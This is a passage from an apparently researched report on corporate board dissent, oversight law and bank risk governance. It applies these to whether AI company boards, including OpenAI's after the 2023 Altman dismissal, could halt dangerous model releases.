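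A vote in favour does not always mean agreement either. Directors often disagreed during the discussion, and many of those in the minority then voted with the majority. About 97% of votes were unanimous, so anyone who read only the votes would have missed most of the doubts.

### Who dissents in China

Chinese listed companies have had to disclose how their independent directors vote since 2004, so researchers can study dissent on a much larger scale. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, found 859 proposals between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. They estimate that such dissent occurred at about 0.6% of board meetings. The dissenter was alone in more than two-thirds of the cases, and 92% of the proposals passed anyway.

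Jiang and colleagues studied why directors dissent by comparing directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so the results can't be explained by some boards receiving worse proposals. Directors who shared a university, employer, military unit or home region with the chair, the chief executive or the ultimate owner were less likely to dissent. Directors in their first term, who could still hope for a second, had about 20% lower odds of dissenting than colleagues in their second and final term. Lawyers dissented most, and people who ran other companies dissented least.

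Independent directors in China are typically appointed by the board's chair, who is more powerful than the chief executive. Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that these directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them had left the board. Dissent also clustered in the 60 days before either the chair or the director left. That period makes up only 4% of an average director's tenure but accounted for 27% of the dissent, about nine times the rate at other times. The published version (2015) attributes this to reciprocity, with directors supporting the person who appointed them because they feel indebted for the seat.

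The clustering before departures has other possible explanations. A director may leave because of a quarrel with the chair, and trouble at a company may lead both to dissent and to a new chair. But some departures are unrelated to quarrels or company trouble. In a summary of the research, Khanna and Ma (2013) note that the Communist Party regularly moves the chairs of state-owned companies from board to board, and that independent directors must leave after six years.

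The finding on chairs who have left is the closest direct evidence for the idea behind co-option, that directors defer to the person under whom they joined. It also suggests that they defer to the person rather than the post, since the deference weakens when someone else takes over. An AI company whose founder is still in charge has not had such a change.

The two Chinese studies reached different conclusions about what happens to dissenters. Jiang and colleagues found that companies reappointed 44.6% of them, compared with 55.6% of the colleagues who had voted in favour, but that dissenters later gained more seats at other companies and were less likely to face regulatory penalties. Ma and Khanna found that dissenters were more likely to drop out of the market for directors, at an estimated cost of more than 10% of their annual income. The results may differ partly because the studies use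 different records. Jiang and colleagues used individual votes, and they say that Ma and Khanna relied on opinions that a company's independent directors issued jointly.

Although dissent rarely stopped a proposal, it alerted people outside the company. Jiang and colleagues found that share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% around the disclosure, banks lent less to the company afterwards, and the securities regulator almost always investigated. Ma and Khanna put the fall at about 1%. A director who loses a vote can therefore still set off a response, but only because the vote is public. American companies do not have to publish directors' votes, so if a director of an American AI company voted against a release and lost, the dissent would normally be recorded only in the minutes.

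### What directors settle before the vote

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach believed that most of a board's work, including its decisions, takes place in the boardroom, but directors tend to disagree. For *How Shareholder Voice Shapes Board Agendas* (2026), Malenko, Masulis and Wang interviewed a corporate lawyer and seven directors who between them had served at 19 Chinese companies. All eight said that directors are active before meetings. Stevenson and Radin had earlier interviewed directors at 14 American companies, all of whom said that the main decisions came before the meeting.

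A record without dissent could mean that the directors gave in, or that they objected privately and got what they wanted. Malenko and colleagues looked for signs of the second possibility in 10.8 million votes by directors of Chinese companies from 2005 to 2018. Boards rejected only 274 of 1.2 million proposals. Dissent was rare among every kind of director, but its rate depended heavily on who had appointed the director.

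| Director | Dissent on all proposals | Dissent on major related-party deals |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed by the largest shareholder | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Formally independent | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| Appointed by another large shareholder | 0.32% | 0.78% |

Related-party deals are transactions with people or companies connected to the company, and a controlling shareholder can use them to take money out of the company. Directors appointed by another large shareholder dissented on these deals about seven times as often as formally independent directors. The appointing shareholder stood to lose money and could support its directors in a dispute. Shareholders may be more likely to seek a board seat at companies they distrust, which would exaggerate the difference. But when Malenko and colleagues compared votes on the same proposal, directors whose appointing shareholders held larger stakes still dissented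 more on these deals.

A rule change made it possible to test whether such directors also have influence before a vote. After 2014, companies listed in Shenzhen had to show how shareholders with less than 5% had voted at shareholder meetings more prominently than companies listed in Shanghai did. This made it easier for a shareholder just under 5% to embarrass a Shenzhen company. Where shareholders with 4% to 5% had appointed directors, the number of related-party deals reaching the board fell in Shenzhen relative to Shanghai. There was no significant change where the shareholder held 5% to 6%.

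Directors can have influence that never appears in a vote if management expects trouble for ignoring them. Management at an AI company might likewise not propose a risky release it expected the board to refuse. But directors have this influence only over decisions that management believes it must bring to the board, and the directors in this study were defending their sponsors' money. A director worried about harm to the public may have no sponsor who can make a comparable threat.

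### Flattery, favours and exclusion

Surveys of American directors help explain why so few object openly. In a study summarised by Emerald Group Publishing, Westphal and Stern asked 760 outside directors at 300 large and medium-sized companies how often they had complimented particular colleagues, done them personal favours, criticised management's proposals or given advice. Over the next two years, 169 of the directors gained a seat on another board where one of those colleagues was chief executive or sat on the nominating committee.

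Directors who monitored management more were less likely to get such a seat. Giving advice seven times a year instead of twice raised the chance by about 30%, while a couple of extra compliments, one more favour and one fewer disagreement on strategy over a year raised it by more than 70%. An earlier study by the same researchers, which Kellogg Insight (2008) describes, found a similar pattern among managers who wanted a seat on a board where their own chief executive was already a director. One fewer challenge to the chief executive, two more compliments and one favour raised the likelihood by 64%.

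Westphal and Stern controlled for friendship, management experience and social status, but agreeable people may have other qualities that boards want. Their results still suggest that removing the chief executive from the nominating committee would not be enough, because much of the reward for flattery came from fellow directors on these committees. Women and members of ethnic minorities gained less than white men did from flattery and from giving advice, and were penalized more for monitoring.

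Westphal and Khanna (2003), in *Keeping Directors In Line*, found that directors tended to shut out colleagues who had helped another board gain more control over its managers, for example by not asking for their opinion. The experience made those colleagues less likely to support such changes again. A director of an AI company who insisted on halting a release might face similar treatment on other boards, particularly boards in the same circle of technology companies and investors.

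The American and Chinese findings on careers seem to conflict. Jiang and colleagues found that in China, younger directors and those with a stronger public reputation dissented more, apparently to build or protect their reputations, whereas Westphal and Stern found that in the United States, challenging management hurts a director's career. The difference may depend on who can see the challenge. Chinese companies publish dissent, so outsiders can admire it, while in American boardrooms usually only the people it annoyed know about it.

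### What part-time directors can know

Boivie, Bednar and their co-authors reviewed almost 300 articles for *Are boards designed to fail?* (2016) and concluded that outside directors at most large companies cannot monitor managers effectively all the time, even if they are qualified and motivated. Three of the researchers list ten obstacles in *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (FM magazine, 2016), including directors' other demanding jobs, the company's size and complexity, and board habits such as deferring to the chief executive. Their example is General Electric, which in 2015 had $117 billion in revenue, more than 300,000 employees and businesses from aviation to water treatment. Its part-time directors met 13 times that year.

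Some companies may be "too big to monitor", according to the review that Conversable Economist (2016) quotes. The review bases this judgement on many indirect findings from other people's studies and does not measure how much a director can absorb. The judgement also has to fit with the evidence that boards became more willing to dismiss failing chief executives after the exchange rules of 2002. The two could be reconciled if, as Boivie and his co-authors argue, boards do better in short bursts, when directors can give their full attention to a single question, such as an acquisition or the replacement of a chief executive.

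Directors could set aside a week before the release of a new AI model to read the test results and question the testers. There is no obvious time to review a gradual increase in how much freedom the company gives a model inside its own systems, because no particular day calls for a decision. Even for a release, directors need to know that it is coming, and OpenAI's former directors have complained that management did not always tell them. The evidence suggests that directors can understand a danger if someone brings it to them as a specific decision, but they are unlikely to find it themselves.

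Boivie and his co-authors suggest appointing more company insiders to boards, because the chief executive is now the only insider on most American boards. An AI company could give a seat to its head of safety testing, who would know far more than any outsider about what a model can do. But that person would normally work for the chief executive, and would have to contradict their own boss in front of the board if the two disagreed.

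### Boards in the laboratory

Experiments have tested whether uninformed outsiders can control informed insiders. In *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior* (2003), Gillette, Noe and Rebello had volunteers play board members. The insiders knew whether a project was good but stood to gain from policies that harmed the institution. The outsiders knew less, but their payments gave them a reason to favor what was best for it. Boards with a majority of outsiders tended to choose the better policy despite the outsiders' ignorance.

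This is encouraging about information, but the experiment did not test whether outsiders would be willing to oppose insiders, because the researchers set the payments that made the outsiders trustworthy. No outsider owed a seat to an insider or hoped for another one. In a later experiment, the same researchers found that boards with a separate supervisory tier tended to be too cautious, often rejecting good projects. That caution would matter to an AI company's shareholders, though people exposed to its products might accept it.

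Morck (2008), in *Behavioral Finance in Corporate Governance*, took up the question of willingness. He argued that directors go along with bad decisions partly because people are inclined to obey authority, and he based this on the experiments of the psychologist Stanley Milgram in the 1960s. Milgram's volunteers believed that they were giving another person increasingly strong electric shocks on the instructions of an experimenter. The victim was an actor and received none. In the standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest voltage. Changing the situation changed the result:

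- When two other participants, also actors, refused to go on, only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end.
- When the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, about a fifth did.
- When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, none of 20 did.

Morck inferred that boards need members willing to dissent, a chair who is not the chief executive, and committees that meet without the chief executive.

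The comparison has weaknesses, since directors formally outrank the chief executive, have time to think, and can take legal advice. The harm in Milgram's laboratory was also immediate, whereas harm from an AI model would be uncertain and would fall on strangers. This probably makes directors more compliant, because Milgram's volunteers obeyed less when they were close to the victim. Only 30% continued to the end when they had to press the victim's hand onto the shock plate.

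The evidence on dissenting peers is also weaker than it looks. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated Milgram's experiment in a milder form that stopped at 150 volts. 70% of volunteers were ready to go further, as were 63% of those who had first seen one other person refuse, a difference that could be due to chance. One dissenting director may therefore not be enough. Two or three who have talked beforehand and object together would be closer to Milgram's version and harder to exclude socially.

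Together, the experiments, surveys and voting records suggest that a director's willingness to object depends at least as much on situation as on character. Directors are more likely to object when the person who appointed them has left, when someone outside will support them, and probably when colleagues object too.

Meeting without the chief executive may also help, but it was rare in the Israeli companies, whose chief executives could not be directors but attended nearly every meeting. Directors of an AI company could ask the chief executive to leave before they discussed a dangerous model, though whoever explained the test results would probably still report to the chief executive.

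## Boards and disasters: banks, misconduct and safety failures

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 hit hundreds of banks with different kinds of boards at the same time, so it can be used to test the plausible idea that directors who readily challenge a chief executive prevent more disasters. A failing bank also resembles a dangerous AI model in that much of the damage falls on people who do not own the company.

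### Independent boards in the financial crisis

In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, Beltratti and Stulz (2012) compared the share returns of large banks around the world between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks that looked better governed, because their boards were more shareholder-friendly, generally lost more, and so did banks whose shares had done best in 2006. Beltratti and Stulz favour the explanation that these banks had taken risks that investors liked until the losses came. In lecture slides, Stulz (2012) adds that the banks with shareholder-friendly boards were already closer to insolvency in 2006, and that there is no theoretical reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk.

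Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, studied 296 banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. They counted any director who was not a full-time employee as independent, including gray directors. Between January 2007 and September 2008, the average firm's shares fell 29%. For every ten percentage points more independent directors on the board, the return was about four percentage points lower, after allowing for the firm's country, size and debt.

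Firms with more outside directors had not taken more risk before the crisis. Their estimated chance of default at the end of 2006 was no higher, and their share prices had not been significantly more volatile. Firms in which institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension funds, held larger stakes had taken more risk.

Independent boards raised more new capital during the crisis. Of the 296 firms, 57 sold new shares, worth about 2% of their assets on average. Selling shares at depressed prices is expensive for existing shareholders, because much of the benefit goes to lenders, whose loans become safer. Around the announcement of a sale, the firm's shares fell about 2.3% relative to the world market, and the cost of insuring its debt against default fell slightly. When Erkens and colleagues left out the firms that had raised capital, the link between independence and poor returns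 was no longer significant.

Independent boards therefore look worse in this study partly because they raised capital, which helped other people. Firms that raised capital were also less likely to disappear from the stock exchange than firms with similar earlier returns that did not, although this result is significant only at the 10% level. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a board to accept a loss to prevent a larger one. But when these firms raised capital, the danger was already plain to everyone, and a firm that did not do so risked intervention by its regulator. The independent boards had not measurably reduced risk while the danger was still hard to see, which is when a board would have to stop an AI model.

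### Independence from shareholders

A board can serve its shareholders faithfully and still accept a dangerous amount of risk. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, funded by $95 billion of debt and $5 billion of shareholders' equity. It can earn $1 billion safely, or take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $10 billion or losing $20 billion.

| Gain or loss, $ billion | Safe plan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
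|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +1 | +10 | −5 | +2.5 |
| Lenders and deposit insurers | 0 | 0 | −15 | −7.5 |
| Total | +1 | +10 | −20 | −5 |

The gamble destroys $5 billion on average, but shareholders prefer it because they cannot lose more than the $5 billion they own. Directors with no tie to the chief executive would also choose it if they cared only about shareholders, but the chief executive might object. Erkens and colleagues cite the argument that managers often want less risk than shareholders do, because their careers and privileges depend on the firm's survival.

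Independence from the chief executive is therefore separate from independence from shareholders, and the exchange rules deal only with the first. According to NYSE's commentary, the concern is independence from management, so a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director. An AI company's board could be fully independent under these rules even if its members represented investors who would profit from an early release.

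*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. The results did not come from powerful chief executives picking compliant experts. In a 2011 summary of a draft, Minton and colleagues suggest that the experts understood how shareholders gain from risk, or were more comfortable with complicated financial products. The draft also found that banks with larger and more independent boards took less risk, a result that neither of the international studies found. The three studies cover different banks and define a good board differently, so the effect of independence on risk before the crisis remains unsettled.

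The result on expertise is a warning for AI companies, which need directors who understand the technology. A director who has spent a career building AI models may be as comfortable with their risks as the bankers were with mortgage securities. Experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, or in managing hazards in another industry, might have a different effect, but the banking studies did not distinguish between experts in this way.

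Making directors independent of shareholders would mean limiting the directors' financial stake in the company and investors' power to remove them. This would remove one reason to put shareholders ahead of the public, but directors would still need a legal duty or a personal commitment to protect people outside the company.

### Risk officers and risk committees

Banks also employ people whose whole job is to find and limit risks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined whether it matters how much standing these people have. For 72 large American banking groups, they built a yearly index from six facts:

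- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole group
- whether that officer held executive rank
- whether he or she was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

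They measured the risk of large losses by how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days, about 13 days a year. The average fall on those days was 4.7%. It was about 4.4% for banks whose index was one standard deviation above average, and about 4.1% when a bank's own index rose by one standard deviation over time. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better share returns in 2007 and 2008.

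These differences are modest, and they concern bad days on the stock market, not the collapse of a bank. The index also measures more than whether a bank had a risk officer. In 1994, 40% of the banks had one, and by 2008, at the height of the crisis, all of them did. The officer was among the five highest-paid executives at 11% of banks in 1994 and at 44% in 2009.

A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, without the officer causing the reduction in risk. Ellul and Yerramilli's further statistical tests suggest that this cannot explain the whole result, though they accept that the officer's effect is very hard to separate from that of the bank's existing caution.

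Banks did not learn much from a near miss either. Those whose shares had the worst days during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade, and did not strengthen them any faster. This gives some reason to doubt that a smaller AI accident would make companies more careful before a large one, as some people hope.

The risk function was weaker at banks whose chief executive had served longer and stronger at banks with more independent boards. Independent directors may reduce risk indirectly, by insisting on a strong risk officer, even if they could not spot a dangerous investment themselves. But the link with board independence was no longer significant when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, possibly because boards changed too little to show an effect.

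Aebi et al. (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns in the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. *Risk governance*, a study of American banks after regulators intervened, found better performance and a lower risk of large losses at banks whose boards adopted "risk appetite" practices, in which directors decide in advance how much risk the bank may take.

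An AI company could apply these findings by giving its head of safety testing executive rank, high pay and a direct line to the board, and by having directors approve the conditions for release before anyone knows the test results. Directors would then need less courage when deciding on a release, because the chief executive would have to ask for an exception to an existing rule. However, banks could base such rules on decades of data on loan losses and market crashes, while limits on what an AI model may do have to rest on tests whose relation to real harm is much less certain.

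### Fraud and other misconduct

Fraud, like a dangerous test result, does the most harm when nobody tells the board. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, measured the share of a company's top executives and directors who were appointed during the current chief executive's tenure. This measure is similar to co-option, but it includes managers as well as the board. Companies with a higher share were more likely to commit fraud and less likely to be caught. Their chief executives were also less likely to lose their jobs when fraud was discovered.

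The finding on detection makes the evidence harder to interpret, because researchers can only count frauds that someone discovered. Suppose 10 of every 100 ordinary companies commit fraud and half of them are caught, while 15 of every 100 companies with a well-connected chief executive commit fraud and a third of them are caught. Both groups then have five known frauds per 100 companies, so a simple count would show no difference. Researchers therefore have to estimate the chances of fraud and of discovery separately, which requires more assumptions than counting.

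The results held when Khanna and colleagues used the deaths of executives and directors to separate cause from effect. In a 2014 summary, they report that shared schools, past employers and clubs had mostly insignificant effects on detection and on whether the chief executive kept the job after a fraud. Being appointed during a chief executive's tenure seems to matter more in this setting than having known the chief executive before.

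An independent audit committee was the only usual check on management that weakened the link between fraud and the appointments a chief executive makes. Unlike most other committees, audit committees have a narrow task and an outside auditor who reports to them. A safety committee that depends on briefings from managers has no equivalent of that auditor, even if all its members are independent.

More ordinary wrongdoing shows a similar pattern. In *Fiduciary duty or loyalty*, Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues (2021) matched data on co-option with penalties that American companies paid between 2001 and 2015. A one-standard-deviation rise in co-option was associated with 4.3% more misconduct, equal to about $323,000 in fines. Companies with more independent directors appointed before the chief executive had significantly fewer incidents. Environmental and workplace violations, whose victims are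 usually not shareholders, increased most with co-option.

Zaman and colleagues found that co-opted directors attended fewer meetings and put fewer items on the agenda, which is consistent with weaker monitoring. But the link between co-option and misconduct was stronger where the chief executive had less power, which fits poorly with the idea that powerful chief executives use co-option to escape control.

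They also used sudden deaths of chief executives as a test. When a chief executive dies, every remaining director predates the successor, so co-option drops at once. But because the leader has also changed, it is hard to tell whether a change in the company's behaviour comes from the new chief executive or from the directors' freedom from the old one.

Neither study is about catastrophes, and the typical penalty was small enough for a large company to treat as a cost of business. The evidence on detection is more relevant, because it suggests that bad news is less likely to be reported within a company when the chief executive has appointed most of the people who might pass it on.

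### The duty of oversight

Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors who fail to oversee their company. The suit is on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company and not to the people its products injured. Because most companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, shareholders have to show bad faith. They can do so by showing that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its reports.

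The modern duty of oversight comes from the 1996 *Caremark* ruling. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million in fines and repayments over arrangements that rewarded doctors for referring patients. Its directors knew about contracts with doctors, but experts had told them the company's practices were lawful, though open to challenge. Chancellor William Allen, the head of Delaware's business court, saw no sign of a sustained failure of oversight and approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes him calling a claim of failed oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

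For years these claims almost always failed, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) Delaware's Supreme Court allowed one to go ahead. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with the bacterium listeria, and three people died. Tests had repeatedly found listeria in its plants before the outbreak, and managers knew. According to the complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The minutes recorded favourable news about hygiene but not the bad test results. The court held that these failures could amount to bad faith.

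The court also had to decide whether enough directors could be impartial about the company suing its managers. One director was a former finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign to name a college building after him. The court doubted his independence even though he had retired from the company.

Blue Bell's directors faced a simpler problem than an AI company's board deciding whether to halt work on a system. Listeria was a well-known hazard, the tests were cheap and reliable, and safety regulations already existed. The directors needed no expertise to ask for the results. An AI company's board could make the same mistake by never asking for test results, but if it did ask, it would still have to work out what they meant.

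Boeing is a closer match. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after new flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In 2021 a Delaware judge let an oversight suit against the directors proceed. According to the shareholders, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and managers did not regularly report to the board on it. Employees' safety complaints reached managers but not the board. After the first crash, the directors accepted the assurances of the chief executive, who also chaired the board, and treated the accident mainly as a publicity and legal problem. They did not consider grounding the aircraft until after the second crash.

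Nearly all of these directors were formally independent, so the exchange rules could not have prevented the failure. The case settled for $237.5 million, among the largest settlements of its kind, and the directors' insurers paid.

Like an AI developer, Boeing was racing a competitor and relying on technology that few of its directors could assess. But Boeing had decades of accident investigations to learn from, a regulator that certified its aircraft, and almost five months' warning between the first crash and the second. If an AI catastrophe has no precedent, directors might have to act on warnings like the employees' complaints, before any accident.

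### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Boeing's directors changed their oversight after the crashes, and in 2026 the change protected them in court. The board had set up an aerospace safety committee, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026). Shareholders sued again after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, arguing among other things that the board kept ambitious production targets despite knowing of safety risks. The court dismissed the case on August 13, 2026. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that knowing about general safety risks was not enough to show bad faith.

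The ruling suggests that the duty would require little of an AI company's board. Directors who set up a safety committee, receive its reports and keep the release date anyway would probably meet their legal obligation if they acted in good faith. Courts hold directors liable much more often for failing to monitor risks than for making bad decisions about risks they did monitor.

The courts have still let some claims go ahead. In September 2025, a judge allowed most claims against former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug company, for failing to oversee compliance with drug regulations (Bonadurer, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). Claims against directors of eXp World Holdings, an online property brokerage, also went ahead in January 2026 (McCormick 2026, *Los Angeles City Employees’ Retirement System v. Sanford*). The complaint alleges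 that leading sales agents drugged and raped colleagues at company events, and that the directors failed to respond to repeated reports.

The eXp case shows several ways a warning can fail to produce action. No written policy required managers to pass such complaints to the board. In October 2020 an agent sent executives an eleven-page memo, which the founder and chief executive allegedly read. At an audit committee meeting in early November, the chair asked whether anyone knew of material allegations of discrimination, and the chief executive said he did not. Another director later heard from twenty survivors and raised the matter at two board meetings. The company did not renominate that director.

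The founder and three allies had agreed to vote together and held about half the shares. McCormick refused to rule that such a group owes a duty of oversight as shareholders, although its members can owe one as directors or officers. The people with the power to replace an AI company's board may therefore have no legal duty to make sure the board oversees the company. The facts of this case are allegations. The alleged dangers were serious crimes that anyone could recognise, so the case is better evidence of how boards treat an inconvenient warning than of how they judge an uncertain one.

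Oversight claims rarely reach trial. According to Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, an $8 billion claim against Meta directors, tried in July 2025, was perhaps the first involving a public company's director to get that far. The parties settled on the second day of the trial, so the court did not rule on how closely a board must oversee its company's founder.

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a suit in a California federal court that accuses Google's parent company of unlawfully training models on creative works, images and voiceprints. The claims concern copyright and personal data rather than the release of a model that might help someone build a weapon.

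A 2009 ruling on Citigroup may be a better guide to catastrophic risk. Shareholders accused the bank's directors of ignoring warnings about subprime mortgages, and the court dismissed the claims because the duty of oversight did not make directors liable for misjudging business risk. That duty has mostly helped shareholders whose companies broke the law. A court might likewise treat a lawful but reckless AI release as a business decision. Laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, could change this by making a broken safety promise a breach of law that directors would be expected to watch for.

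Courts can also protect directors who do act. In *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026), the court upheld three directors' decision to dismiss the chief executive of the Market Basket supermarket chain. His supporters had promoted a customer boycott, and some had trespassed on company property to rally others. The court found that he had not proved his claim that the directors acted in bad faith to benefit his sisters. The sisters' side of the family held most of the shares, so the directors had little reason to fear that the owners would reverse their decision.

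## OpenAI: a dismissal reversed and a safety committee with power to halt releases

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they did not answer to shareholders, as Market Basket's directors did, yet he was back as chief executive within five days. A committee of directors has since gained an explicit power to halt releases, and in 2026 the company paused training and shelved a model it had planned to release.

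### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board also governed a commercial subsidiary. The six directors were Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and board chair), Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist), and three outsiders who held no shares in OpenAI. The outsiders were the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner of a Georgetown University research centre, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

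OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders to elect directors, so the board filled its own vacancies, and Altman had been a director from the start. But D'Angelo and McCauley joined in 2018, the year before he became chief executive, and only Toner joined afterwards. Co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, was therefore 17% (one of six), compared with an average of 47% in the sample that Coles and colleagues studied. If their findings apply to a company like OpenAI, this board should have been more willing than most to act against its chief executive.

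On 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples. Brockman lost the chair and then resigned. If all six directors had voted, the three outsiders would have needed Sutskever's support for a majority. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever had been weighing concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year.

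### How the decision came undone

The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and expected a smooth transition. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America reported. Nearly all OpenAI employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote, but together they could have moved most of the company's work elsewhere.

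Altman returned under an agreement that also replaced most of the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat. In OpenAI's announcement of his return, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

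This closely matched the bargain in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, because a chief executive who was hard to replace negotiated over who would oversee him. Altman did not get everything. One of the directors who had dismissed him kept a seat, he stayed off the board until March 2024, and the new directors commissioned an outside review.

### The review and the sworn testimony

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, interviewing dozens of people and reading more than 30,000 documents. Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back, oversaw it. The board published only a summary, in which OpenAI reported these findings:

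- A breakdown in trust between the board and Altman led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.
- The board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons.
- The board acted on a shortened timetable, did not warn important stakeholders, and held no full inquiry. Altman had no opportunity to respond to its concerns.
- The board had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but his conduct did not oblige it to.

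Several of the people involved later gave evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Three witnesses, including a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, gave testimony suggesting that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling that mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). When Altman testified, Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all said under oath that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, The Mendocino Voice reports. A lawyer's summary of hostile testimony deserves some caution, but Murati did say in her recorded evidence that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth.

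The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict addressed Musk's claims, not whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

A dispute about trust can still affect safety, because directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about a release. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

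### Beaten by outside pressure, or badly prepared?

On one reading, a capable board lost to people with more power. The directors had the legal authority to act, and one of them had thought about the problem for a year. Senior people who had worked closely with Altman later supported the complaint under oath. Taylor told reporters that the review found the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal. Microsoft and the staff reversed the decision without showing that the charge was false. Many employees also held shares that would have lost value if the business had broken up.

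On the other reading, the board misjudged its position and did not foresee that dismissing Altman would destabilise the company. It accused him publicly without giving an example, so employees had to decide whether to support a leader they knew without being able to assess the charge against him. It also appointed a successor who soon joined the campaign to bring Altman back.

Consulting investors and senior staff beforehand would have been risky, because it might have alerted the chief executive. But the directors could have secured the commitment of the successor they had chosen and prepared evidence they were willing to publish. This would have improved their chances of making the dismissal last, though it might not have been enough with nearly the whole staff against them.

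Employees have much less to accept when a release is halted than when their leader is replaced. But if the chief executive resists a halt, the board's last resort is still dismissal, and OpenAI's directors know that the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman was reversed within days.

### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, under the control of the nonprofit, which became the OpenAI Foundation. An earlier plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to the new plan on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

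- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even for a model that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
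- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may observe all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- Within a year, a second Foundation director had to be someone who did not sit on the company's board.
- The Foundation must tell the California attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority.

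The rule on safety and security is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation. It addresses the conflict in the banking example between shareholders and everyone else. A director who votes to release a dangerous model for the revenue would violate the company's charter.

The committee's power is also hard to remove quietly because it rests on a 2024 board resolution, a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, and the agreement with California, which a San Francisco court can interpret. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the original restructuring plan, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as safety and security issues. The California agreement lets the committee oversee development as well as release but mentions halting only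 releases, so it is unclear whether the committee could stop a training run or withdraw a model from use inside the company.

### The committee and the two boards

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024). That September the company made it an independent oversight committee without him. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

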